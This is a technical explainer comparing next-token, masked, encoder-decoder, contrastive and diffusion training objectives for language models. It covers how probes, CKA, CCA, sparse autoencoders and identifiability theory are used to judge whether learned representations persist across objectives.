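# How the training objective shapes a language model's representations: masked, next-token, encoder-decoder, contrastive and diffusion training compared

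## The training objectives and the ways of comparing representations

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, each layer first mixes information between positions, a step called attention, and then processes each position separately. A representation is the vector that the model holds for a token, or for a whole text, at a given layer. Representations depend on the network's weights, which a training algorithm adjusts in small steps to lower a number called the loss. The training objective is the rule for computing the loss.

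Most large language models are trained to predict the next token from the text so far. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned instead by filling in hidden words, and T5 and BART learned by repairing damaged text. Sentence encoders, which power much of semantic search, learn to place related texts close together. Diffusion language models, the newest group, start from a sequence of blanks and fill it in over several steps. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens and found it roughly competitive with Meta's LLaMA3 8B, a next-token model.

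If one of these objectives replaces next-token prediction and the training text stays similar, what stays the same inside the model? For example, a next-token model may have a direction in its vector space that separates singular from plural nouns. That direction could come from English itself, in which case a model trained with any decent objective would learn it, or it could come from training to predict the next word. The answer depends on how "the same" is defined and on how many other things changed along with the objective.

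### Five losses on one sentence

Take the sentence "The chef burned the soup" and let each word be one token.

A next-token model predicts "chef" from "The", "burned" from "The chef", and so on up to "soup" from "The chef burned the". For a text of $L$ tokens the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Each term is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability shrinks. All the token-level losses below have terms of this kind. They differ only in the conditions after the bar and the set of tokens in the sum.

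In masked language modelling the model receives a damaged copy of the text, $\tilde{x}$, for instance "The chef □ the soup", and predicts "burned" from the words on both sides. With $M$ for the set of chosen positions,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

BERT's training typically selects 15% of the tokens as targets, replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with a random word, and leaves the last 10% unchanged (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). A visible word may therefore be wrong, or may itself be a target, so BERT has some reason to keep a usable prediction at visible positions too. BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original document, so a comparison between BERT and a GPT model is never purely a comparison of two ways of predicting words.

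Masked diffusion starts by drawing a mask rate $t$ between 0 and 1, then hides each token with probability $t$. A draw of 0.6 might give "□ chef □ □ soup", and the model predicts "The", "burned" and "the", all at once, from the two words left. The next example gets a new rate. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right].$$

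Encoder-decoder denoising uses two networks. In T5, the encoder receives a damaged text such as "The chef □ soup", where a single marker replaces a whole missing span. The decoder then generates "burned the" from left to right, using the encoder's vectors at each step. BART's decoder generates the entire original sentence instead. If $y$ is the text the decoder has to produce and $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged text, the loss is $-\sum_j \log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, \tilde{x})$, which is next-token prediction also conditioned on $\tilde{x}$.

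A contrastive objective predicts no words at all. The model reads complete texts and turns each into one vector. "The chef burned the soup" comes with a partner, perhaps "The cook let the soup scorch", and the other texts in the training batch ("Trains run late on Sundays") serve as wrong answers. Writing $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the vectors of a pair, cos for cosine similarity and $\tau$ for a constant that sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses, the usual form is

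$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}.$$

| Objective | Reads | Predicts | Usual attention mask | Targets in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | the tokens so far | the following token | causal | about 1,000 |
| Masked language modelling at 15% | damaged text, both sides | the chosen tokens | bidirectional | 150 |
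| Masked diffusion | damaged text, both sides | the hidden tokens | bidirectional | 500 on average |
| Encoder-decoder denoising | damaged text, plus the decoder's own output so far | missing stretches (T5) or the whole text (BART) | bidirectional encoder, causal decoder | about 150 plus markers (T5), about 1,000 (BART) |
| Contrastive | whole texts | which text is the partner | either | no tokens |

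The last column matters because models trained on the same text can learn from very different numbers of predictions. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the same ranking: during training, a causal model predicts almost every token, a masked diffusion model predicts half of them on average, and a traditional masked model predicts 15 to 25%. The predictions also differ in difficulty, since a gap with words on both sides is usually easier to fill than the next word of an unfinished sentence. If BERT lacks something that a next-token model has, one possible reason is that it had too few targets.

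### Masked diffusion as masked language modelling with a random rate

The second and third losses differ in only two ways: masked diffusion draws a new mask rate each time, and it divides the loss by that rate. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) derives the division from a process that gradually masks a text. At time $t$, each token is still visible with probability $\alpha_t$, which falls from 1 to 0. Generation reverses this process. The paper derives a bound on the text's likelihood that simplifies to a cross-entropy on masked tokens, weighted by $-\alpha'_t/(1-\alpha_t)$. This weight is the speed at which tokens are being masked, divided by the share already masked. On the simplest schedule, $\alpha_t = 1-t$, the speed is 1 and the share is $t$, so the weight is $1/t$, as *Trion-1* (2026) spells out. Sahoo and colleagues therefore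 call the objective a weighted average of masked-language-modelling losses.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) interprets the weight as compensating for the expected number of hidden positions. At a rate of 0.1, a text of 1,000 tokens has about 100 hidden positions, and each has a weight of 10. At a rate of 0.8, it has about 800, and each has a weight of 1.25. The total weight is about 1,000 in both cases.

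But there is more to it than bookkeeping, as a text of just two tokens shows. With probability $t^2$ both are hidden and the model has to guess each from nothing. With probability $t(1-t)$ only the first is hidden, and likewise for only the second. Divide by $t$, average over all rates from 0 to 1, and every one of the four possible predictions ends up with a weight of exactly one half. Regrouped, the loss is

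$$\tfrac12\big[-\log p(x_1) - \log p(x_2 \mid x_1)\big] + \tfrac12\big[-\log p(x_2) - \log p(x_1 \mid x_2)\big].$$

For a two-token text, the masked diffusion objective averages left-to-right and right-to-left next-token prediction. For longer texts, it averages over every possible order of the tokens, and Xue and colleagues set out the general identity. Models that learn to predict tokens in arbitrary orders are called any-order autoregressive models, and masked diffusion models are one example.

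Each order of filling in the missing tokens defines a probability for the whole text. The loss is therefore an upper bound on the text's negative log-likelihood, which Nie and colleagues stress as the difference from BERT, and the model can generate text starting with every token masked. A model trained only on texts with 15% of their tokens missing has not been trained for the early steps, when nearly all the tokens are missing.

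*dQwen3.5* (2026) cancels the $1/t$ weight, so every masked token counts the same and training shifts towards heavily masked texts. If masking rates are drawn uniformly, three quarters of the total weight then comes from texts that are more than half masked, compared with one half under $1/t$. According to *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a network of unlimited capacity has the same optimum under any positive weights, because texts with 10 and 900 masked tokens are different inputs and the network can fit each one perfectly. Real networks have limited capacity, so the weighting can affect what they learn, but the practical effect looks modest. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a test with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens, in which the unweighted loss converged faster and kept pace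 for most of training, but the $1/t$ loss finished ahead on both benchmarks. These scores don't show how similar the models' representations are, since two models with equal scores can differ internally.

### Loss and attention mask are separate choices

The attention mask determines which positions a token can attend to. A causal mask allows only the token's own position and earlier ones, while a bidirectional mask allows all positions. In practice, each training loss is nearly always paired with a particular mask. GPT models combine next-token prediction with a causal mask, while BERT and LLaDA combine hidden-token prediction with a bidirectional one. The standard comparison therefore changes both the loss and the mask, and a difference in representations could come from either.

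Next-token prediction is usually paired with a causal mask for a practical reason: the network can predict the next token at every position in one pass, without any position having access to its own answer. Under a bidirectional mask, the vector at "chef" could copy "burned" from the next position. Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *ENTP*, nevertheless trained an encoder-only Transformer to predict the next token. One can do this by feeding in each prefix as if it were a complete text, with full attention inside it, but the model must then recompute everything whenever a token is added. They constructed a counting task that such a model can do easily and a causal model cannot do, and also reported better results on addition, in-context learning and language modelling.

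Xue and colleagues trained a causal decoder on masked diffusion, which is possible because masked diffusion is equivalent to predicting tokens in any order. They shuffled the tokens, fed them in that order, and told the network which position came next. (*Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026) starts from the same equivalence.) They compared this model with a left-to-right one, using the same web text and an architecture the size of GPT-2 Small for both. The any-order model learned markedly more slowly at first. A model trained on one fixed random order also lagged behind left-to-right, so the burden of handling many orders does not fully explain the gap. In theory a perfect model reaches the same loss in any order, since the total information in a text does not depend on reading order, so the gap reflects that English is easier to learn from left to right.

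They also held the objective fixed and changed the architecture. The causal version predicted unseen text worse than the bidirectional one. A bidirectional model treats its context as a set of words with positions attached, but a causal model's prediction also depends on the order in which the words arrived, so it has much more to learn. By their formulas, ten tokens give 5,120 distinct conditional probabilities for the bidirectional model and nearly 10 million for the causal one. The gap closed when they averaged the causal model's predictions over several shufflings of the same context, which supports this explanation. Their largest models had about 350 million parameters, and they measured loss and generated text, not representations. The experiment therefore shows that mask and order each have their own effects, but not what those effects look like inside the network.

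Even a careful comparison usually can't separate the effect of the prediction target from that of the attention mechanism. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 next-token and 100 masked-diffusion models the same GPT-2-style backbone, corpus and hyperparameters. That is about as well controlled as the usual design gets, but they report that the two groups still differed in both prediction target and attention mechanism.

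### Probes, similarity scores and sparse autoencoders

The oldest tool is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the model, collects its vectors for a few thousand words with known labels (noun or verb, say), trains a linear classifier on the vectors, and tests it on words held back from training. High accuracy means that a linear classifier can recover the property from the vectors. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, though, because most words are nouns or verbs regardless of context, and a probe can do well by recognising the word. Researchers therefore compare the result with controls. Running the same probe on the input embeddings, before any layer has mixed in context, shows how accurate it can be from word identity alone. Running it on a network with random weights shows what the architecture contributes without training. Training it on arbitrary labels, one per word, shows how much the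 probe can memorise by itself. Researchers disagree about whether probe accuracy can distinguish training objectives at all.

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, object that probes need labelled data for every property of interest and compare two models only indirectly, through their accuracies. Two models can both score 95% and have nothing else in common. Similarity measures compare the vectors directly and need no labels, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting number gives no absolute facts about either model.

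Cosine similarity is the simplest way to compare representations. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It suits vectors from the same model, but it is meaningless between separately trained models because their axes are unrelated. It can be used between two models if one started from the other's weights and has changed little since. Cosine similarity can also change when the same offset is added to both vectors. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1, but adding 10 to both first coordinates gives (11, 0) and (9, 0), which have a cosine of 1.

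Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can compare two spaces whose axes are unrelated. It finds a direction in each space such that the examples' coordinates along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then finds a second pair of directions, and so on, and summarises the correlations in one score. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either space does not change the score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure with this property cannot distinguish between representations once the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. With 500 sentences and vectors of length 768, CCA generally gives a perfect score whatever the models.

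Their alternative was centred kernel alignment, CKA. Put the vectors of $n$ examples from one model into a matrix $X$, one row per example, and those from the other model into $Y$, and subtract the mean from each column. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect it works out, within each model, how similar every example is to every other, and then checks whether the two tables of similarities agree. Rotating a space or scaling it up evenly changes nothing. Stretching it in one direction does.

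Suppose one model places four examples at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the rows of $X$, and another places them at the same points with the first coordinate tripled, the rows of $Y$. Then $X^{\top}X$ has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, $Y^{\top}Y$ has 18 and 2, $Y^{\top}X$ has 6 and 2, and all the other entries are zero. The numerator is 36 + 4 = 40 and the denominator is √8 × √328, about 51.2, so the CKA is about 0.78. Yet a linear probe can read the same information from both models, because it can offset the tripling by using a third of the weight on the first coordinate. CCA gives the pair a perfect 1. If the second model instead set the first coordinate to zero for every example, half the information would be lost and the CKA would be 0.71. A CKA somewhat below 1 can therefore result from either a harmless stretch or a real loss of information, and the two can't be distinguished from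 the score alone.

The case for CKA rests on a test by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained ten convolutional image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while the variants of CCA did so between 1% and 15% of the time. When Kornblith and colleagues tested Transformers, all the measures passed, so the convolutional result doesn't invalidate findings about language models that rely on CCA.

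CKA can also overstate similarity when there are few examples. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a fixed matrix of random numbers with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns, and found that increasing the width alone could raise the standard score to its maximum. They quote an approximation of $p/(p+n+1)$ for the score between two unrelated random representations of equal width $p$ on $n$ examples. With 1,000 sentences, that is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. These figures are not an exact baseline, because real activations are not random noise, but a high CKA between two large models on a small test set may reflect very little agreement. The remedies are a debiased version of the score, which stayed at zero in their tests, and a control with the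 rows of one matrix shuffled. Murphy and colleagues also describe *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022), which showed that moving a subset of the points, or deliberately manipulating the vectors, can change CKA a great deal without changing what the network does.

Sparse autoencoders take the vectors apart instead of scoring them whole. The idea is that a vector is a sum of a few meaningful directions out of a very large stock, and the autoencoder learns the stock. In the notation of Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, who trained them on diffusion models, it turns a vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds $\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$. The loss is

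$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1,$$

so that the rebuilt vector has to be close to the original while most strengths stay at or near zero. Their stock has about 16,000 features per layer. A person or another language model then inspects the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and proposes a meaning for it. Comparing two models this way requires matching features between two stocks, and since each autoencoder has a random start as well, some mismatch is to be expected even between two autoencoders on one and the same model.

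### Decodable, aligned, used

A claim that a feature "persists" under a new objective can mean three things, and these tools measure different ones. The feature is decodable if a probe can recover it from both models' representations. It is aligned if its geometry matches across the models, as measured by CKA, CCA or matching autoencoder features. It is used if the model's computation depends on it, which only an intervention can establish.

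None of the three guarantees the others. The tripled axis above is as decodable as before but less well aligned. If the next layer puts zero weight on that axis, the feature is decodable but unused. Two models might also both use the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are", but store it in arrangements that would get a low CKA score.

Evidence that a model uses a feature is the hardest to get. Wang and colleagues use steering, which means pushing a vector along a feature's direction and watching the output. If the text changes as expected, the direction affects the model's behaviour, but the model does not necessarily rely on the feature without steering. Removing the feature and checking whether the output gets worse is a more direct test. Even then, the removal may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and that unfamiliar state, rather than the missing feature,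 may cause the damage.

### What else could explain a difference

Suppose that a next-token model and a masked model do differ. Before the objective gets the credit, several rival explanations have to go.

Besides the objective, the most obvious difference between models is their training data. LLaDA 8B was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and LLaMA3 8B on 15 trillion from a different collection, so Nie and colleagues' main comparison cannot isolate the effect of the objective, and they suspect that the data explains some of the gaps. They also trained a pair of 1-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, data and settings, which is better suited to comparing objectives. Models trained on the same data can still be at different stages of training. With 100 million distinct tokens, Prabhudesai and colleagues' diffusion models reached their best loss after 500 passes through the text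 and their next-token models after 50, so at 200 passes the next-token models would be past their best while the diffusion models would still be improving.

Differences between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also complicate comparisons. CKA and CCA require each row to represent the same item in both matrices. If one model splits "unbelievable" into two pieces and the other splits it into three, the researcher must choose which vector represents the word in each model. Wu and colleagues used the vector at the last piece. This is sensible for a causal model, because the vector at the first piece is computed without information from the rest of the word.

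Model size and depth also affect these comparisons. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks resemble one another more, so large models may look more alike than small ones whatever the training objective. A feature may also appear at layer 6 in one model and layer 9 in another, and comparing only layers with the same number would make it seem lost when it had only moved. Matching layers by relative depth helps when the models have different numbers of layers, but comparing every pair of layers is safer.

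Initialisation can make models' representations similar as well as different. Engineers often make a diffusion model or a sentence encoder by continuing to train an existing next-token model, called the backbone. Whatever the new model shares with its backbone may simply be left over from the earlier training. Some similarity appears even without training. Wu and colleagues found that randomly initialised models from one family were more alike than models from different families, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. They also acknowledged that their trained families differed in data as well as in objective.

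Comparisons also depend on which position the researcher reads. In a masked model given "The chef □ the soup", the vector at the blank contains a guess at the missing word. When the word is visible, the vector at the same position in the same model contains the word itself. In a next-token model given "The chef burned the soup", the vector at "burned" also contains the word, but it is used to predict "the". A probe for the current word's part of speech would perform very differently in these three cases, and the training objective would explain only part of the difference. Wang and colleagues train separate autoencoders for masked and visible positions for a similar reason. A study that pools the two kinds of position, or that gives a diffusion model only clean text, measures something different from a study that reads the masked positions.

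The last alternative explanation for a difference between two models is chance, since two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds produce different representations. If two such runs have a CKA of 0.85, to take an invented figure, then a CKA of 0.83 between a masked and a next-token model is hardly a finding, but 0.5 is. Measuring this seed-noise baseline is expensive because it requires training at least twice, and Nie and colleagues ran their 8-billion-parameter experiment only once.

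## What theory says two objectives must share, and where they may differ

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models trained with the same recipe assign exactly the same probabilities, then, under a condition on the output vectors, an invertible linear map turns one model's representations in the layer just before the output into the other's. They call this property linear identifiability. It is a reason to expect features to stay the same, up to a linear map, when the random seed changes. Whether it is also a reason to expect this when the objective changes depends on what each objective predicts, and from what.

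### Two models with the same probabilities

The theorem covers models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y' \in S}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))},$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the thing to predict and $S$ is the set of candidates. In a next-token model, $x$ is the text so far, $f(x)$ is the vector that the network computes just before its output layer, and $g(y)$ is the output layer's own vector for token $y$. Both vectors have $M$ coordinates. The product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ is the token's logit, its score before normalisation.

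Suppose that a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities for every input. Pick two candidates, $a$ and $b$. The ratio $p(a \mid x)/p(b \mid x)$ is then the same in both models. The denominators cancel from the ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

$$(g'(a)-g'(b))\cdot f'(x) = (g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x).$$

This is one linear equation connecting $f'(x)$ to $f(x)$, and its coefficients do not depend on $x$. Now collect $M$ such pairs of candidates and make their differences the columns of two square matrices, $D'$ and $D$. The $M$ equations together read $D'^{\top}f'(x) = D^{\top}f(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

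$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (D'^{\top})^{-1}D^{\top}.$$

The same pairs serve for every input, so a single $A$ works for all of them.

Roeder and colleagues require that $M$ suitable pairs exist, and they call this the diversity condition. It requires at least $M+1$ candidates. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is more than large enough for vectors of length 768, but the condition can still fail if the output vectors all lie in a smaller subspace.

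A linear probe with weights $w$ on the second model computes $w\cdot f'(x)$, which equals $(A^{\top}w)\cdot f(x)$, so a probe on the first model with weights $A^{\top}w$ gives identical outputs. A property is therefore linearly decodable from both final layers or from neither. The CKA score between the two layers may still be well below 1, because $A$ can stretch some directions more than others.

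*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition and the assumption that both models' vectors have the same number of coordinates. If $f(x)$ has three coordinates and every output vector has a zero in the third, then the third coordinate of $f(x)$ can be any function of the text without changing any probability. Marconato and colleagues project out directions like this, which don't affect the probabilities, and show that a linear map relates what remains of the two models' representations.

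They then consider linear properties, such as the vector from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, such a property holds in either all or none of the models that share a given next-token distribution. The theorem does not establish which is true for English, or why these properties arise. Where the theorem applies, a linear property of a GPT model follows from the probabilities the model assigns, so retraining to the same probabilities cannot remove it. A masked model assigns different probabilities and could lack the property.

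### How close real pairs come

No two trained models match exactly, and much less follows from a near match. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Nielsen and colleagues (2025) that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence between two next-token distributions does not guarantee similar final representations. This is awkward because next-token training reduces that divergence.

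Nelson and colleagues also measured how well real pairs of models line up. They fitted the best map of a given kind from one model's vectors to the other's and recorded the average remaining distance as a fraction of the largest distance between any two vectors. The models in each pair generally had the same architecture, loss and training data, although one pair of masked autoencoders (image models that fill in missing patches) differed in size.

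| Pair | Reordered axes | Rotation and scaling | Any linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (next-token language models) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, two pairs | 0.197 and 0.218 | 0.109 and 0.104 | 0.036 and 0.048 | 0.145 and 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifiers) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for natural axes in each model separately, then matches them across models. For the language models, it achieved about a quarter of the improvement that the best rotation gave over reordering alone.

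Nelson and colleagues seem generous in calling the linear alignment of the language models excellent. A few outlying vectors can make the largest distance much greater than a typical one, and then an error of 0.131 is not small. The errors are also in-sample, measured on the models' own training data, which makes a linear map with some 590,000 adjustable numbers look better than it is. Even so, the map barely beat a rotation. The figures are more useful as a baseline for how much models differ because of their random seeds alone. A remaining error of 0.13 between a masked and a next-token model, measured in the same way, would be no evidence that the objective matters.

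Most probing experiments read layers well below the output, where the theorem of Roeder and colleagues does not apply. Nelson and colleagues extend the guarantee to a lower layer if the part of the network above it stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. If the network's outputs are also identifiable, two optimal models agree at that layer up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most $c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a bound on the diameter of the cloud of vectors and $c_D$ is a constant that does not depend on the model. The square root is 0.14 at $L=0.01$ and 1.73 at $L=1$, where the bound permits errors larger than the cloud itself unless $c_D$ is small. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, and it would be surprising if the upper half of a language model preserved distances to within 1%.

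### Why the theorem stops at the objective

Roeder and colleagues list GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and a contrastive method called Contrastive Predictive Coding among the models that fit their form. Their theorem relates one GPT-2 to another, or one BERT to another, so it does not imply that the representations of GPT-2 and BERT are linearly related.

In the earlier example, "The chef burned the soup", the next-token model's vector at "chef" has to produce the probabilities of words that can follow "The chef". The masked model's vector at the blank in "The chef □ the soup" has to produce probabilities for words that fit between "The chef" and "the soup". "Quickly" can follow "The chef", but it doesn't fit in the blank. The proof starts from equal ratios $p(a \mid x)/p(b \mid x)$, and here the ratios differ, so the proof doesn't apply. The two models may still resemble each other, perhaps because English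 has a structure that any good predictor has to track, but showing that would need a different argument.

The guarantee does hold between masked diffusion and next-token training in one case. If a masked diffusion model receives "The chef □ □ □", the correct probabilities for the first blank are the next-token probabilities after "The chef" (assuming that the number of blanks provides no information about the missing text). The proof works on any set of inputs where the two objectives have the same correct conditional probabilities. So when only the beginning of a text is visible, the vectors that an ideal diffusion model and an ideal next-token model use to predict the first blank are linearly related, provided the vectors have the same length.

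Training hardly ever produces such inputs, though. With a mask rate drawn uniformly, the chance that exactly the first $k$ of $L$ tokens stay visible is

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^k\,t^{L-k}\,dt = \frac{1}{(L+1)\binom{L}{k}}.$$

The chance that a random training mask leaves exactly the first two words of a five-word sentence visible is 1 in 60. For the first ten tokens of a 1,000-token text, it is about 1 in $10^{26}$, so a real diffusion model's predictions from those ten tokens depend almost entirely on how it generalises from other masks.

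The theorem also does not cover a masked model's vectors at visible positions. When the loss counts only the blanks, $f$ is the vector at a blank, and no term of the loss directly constrains the vector at a visible "soup". Yet researchers usually probe these visible-position vectors when they feed clean text to BERT.

### Contrastive scores and next-token logits

A contrastive model is also related to a next-token model, though less obviously. The link is its ideal score, which has a simple form. Let $s(x,y)$ be the score of a pair, which in the usual loss is the cosine divided by $\tau$. Each $x$ comes with several candidates $y_1, y_2, \dots$. One is the true partner, drawn from $p(y \mid x)$, and the rest are drawn from the general pool, $p(y)$. The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each candidate of being the true partner matches the actual probability.

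The probability that candidate $k$ is the partner is proportional to $p(y_k \mid x)\prod_{j\neq k}p(y_j)$, since in that case $y_k$ came from $x$ and all the others came from the pool. Dividing by $\prod_j p(y_j)$, which is the same for every $k$, gives

$$P(k \mid x, y_1, y_2, \dots) = \frac{p(y_k \mid x)/p(y_k)}{\sum_j p(y_j \mid x)/p(y_j)}.$$

The loss has the same shape with $\exp s(x,y)$ in place of each ratio. The best score is therefore

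$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be anything, because it cancels. A language model's ideal logit is $\log p(y \mid x)$, again plus an arbitrary term in $x$. If $x$ is a prefix and $y$ the next token in both cases, the two differ only by $\log p(y)$, the log of how common the token is overall.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "The chef burned" the word "the" has probability 0.4 and "toast" 0.02, and that their overall frequencies are 0.05 and 0.00001. The language model's logit for "the" is higher by log 20, about 3.0. The contrastive score divides out the frequencies, giving ratios of 8 and 2,000, so "toast" scores higher by log 250, about 5.5. The two models rank the words in opposite order, but their scores for each token differ by an amount that does not depend on the context. In the proof above, this difference only adds a constant to each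 equation, so if the output vectors are diverse, the two versions of $f$ are the same up to a linear map and a fixed shift. If the wrong answers were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary instead of in proportion to frequency, the $\log p(y)$ term would disappear.

The choice of pairs separates a sentence encoder from a language model; the contrastive form of the loss does little by itself. A sentence encoder's $x$ is a complete text and its $y$ is another text, perhaps a paraphrase, so $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the people who built the dataset paired the two. Suppose two sentences $x_1$ and $x_2$ have exactly the same distribution of partners. Applying the proof to one model with these two inputs gives $(g(a)-g(b))\cdot(f(x_1)-f(x_2))=0$ for every pair of candidates $a$ and $b$, and if the candidates are diverse, $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ must be equal. An ideal encoder trained on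 paraphrase pairs that ignore word order would therefore discard word order from its output. An ideal next-token model likewise gives equal final vectors to two prefixes with identical next-token probabilities, but word order usually affects those probabilities, so the final vectors usually reflect it.

Real encoders only approximate this optimum, because a cosine divided by $\tau$ cannot exceed $1/\tau$ and vectors of a few hundred numbers cannot reproduce every table of ratios. In the ideal case, though, the theorem applies to two encoders trained on the same pairs, which is one reason to expect that a simple map could translate between their embedding spaces.

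### Mode blindness

Even when an objective has a unique optimum, the loss may be almost flat in some direction around it. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, found such a direction for masked training and called the problem mode blindness.

Two hypothetical models have learned perfectly what code and prose look like in a corpus that is half of each. The first also has the right proportions, but the second treats code as only a quarter of the corpus. Both receive a Python file with 15% of its tokens hidden. If the visible tokens favour code over prose by a million to one, the first model puts the probability of prose at about 1 in a million and the second at about 3 in a million, so their guesses for the hidden tokens are practically the same. The second model's extra loss is about 0.0000009 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). If every token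 were hidden, its extra loss would be 0.14 nats, about 160,000 times as much.

Cai and Shi prove a general version, assuming that any sufficiently large set of visible tokens identifies the kind of text, with an error probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens. If every mask leaves at least $v$ tokens visible, the extra loss from wrong proportions is at most $Ce^{-cv}$ for constants $C$ and $c$, even when they are badly wrong.

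How much this matters depends on the mask schedule, the rule for how many tokens to hide. If the masking rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that at most $s$ of $N$ tokens stay visible is $(s+1)/(N+1)$, so about 1.1% of 1,000-token examples have ten or fewer visible tokens. With a fixed rate of 15%, the chance of so few visible tokens is negligible, and it is zero if the schedule always hides exactly 150 tokens. Some diffusion training clips the top of the uniform range to reduce variance, which also makes the chance exponentially small.

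Next-token prediction does penalize the wrong proportions, because it starts each text with no context. Summed over a whole text, the penalty is the full 0.14 nats. Masked diffusion with the $1/t$ weight gives the same penalty, because it averages next-token losses over all orders, and each order starts from an empty context. The penalty is still small compared with the total loss, which is thousands of nats for 1,000 tokens.

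In simulations, Cai and Shi used artificial sequences of 63 binary symbols drawn from two sources and trained only the estimate of the two sources' proportions. When 31 symbols were always visible, halving the error should in theory have taken about a billion steps, and no run halved it within 100,000. When one training example in ten had a single visible symbol instead, ordinary gradient descent halved the error in 776 steps.

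Natural text looks less extreme. Cai and Shi trained classifiers to tell Python from English web text and estimated that the remaining uncertainty about which one they were seeing fell about 183-fold as the visible context grew from 1 token to 1,024. A power law fitted the decline better than an exponential between 12 and 256 tokens, but because the classifiers were imperfect, this doesn't establish how the true uncertainty behaves.

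All of this concerns the distribution a model represents, not its hidden states. The second model in the example could have the same internal feature for "this is code" as the first and differ only in how it weighs the two kinds of text when it has little evidence of which kind it is reading. Mode blindness is therefore no reason to expect BERT to lack a feature.

### Dimensions reserved for the mask symbol

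*Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (Meng, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a masked model reserves part of its hidden-state vector space for the mask symbol and does not use that part when it processes ordinary text.

Their evidence comes from RoBERTa, a BERT-style encoder with 12 layers and vectors of length 768. They ran about 5 million tokens through it twice, once with 15% masked and once intact. For each layer they counted how many directions it takes to capture 90% of the variance, which they call the effective rank. In almost every layer the intact text needed fewer directions than the masked text, and the gap was larger in the deeper layers. The vectors at masked positions spread into more directions from layer to layer.

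This spreading is expected because all the masked positions start with the same vector, apart from their position information. By the output, their vectors must support a different prediction for every context, which requires many directions. Meng and colleagues then argue by contradiction that the visible words' vectors cannot cover all of these directions. If the masked vectors always lay within the span of the visible ones, repeated self-attention would pull all the vectors towards a single direction as depth increased, and the masked vectors could not have spread out.

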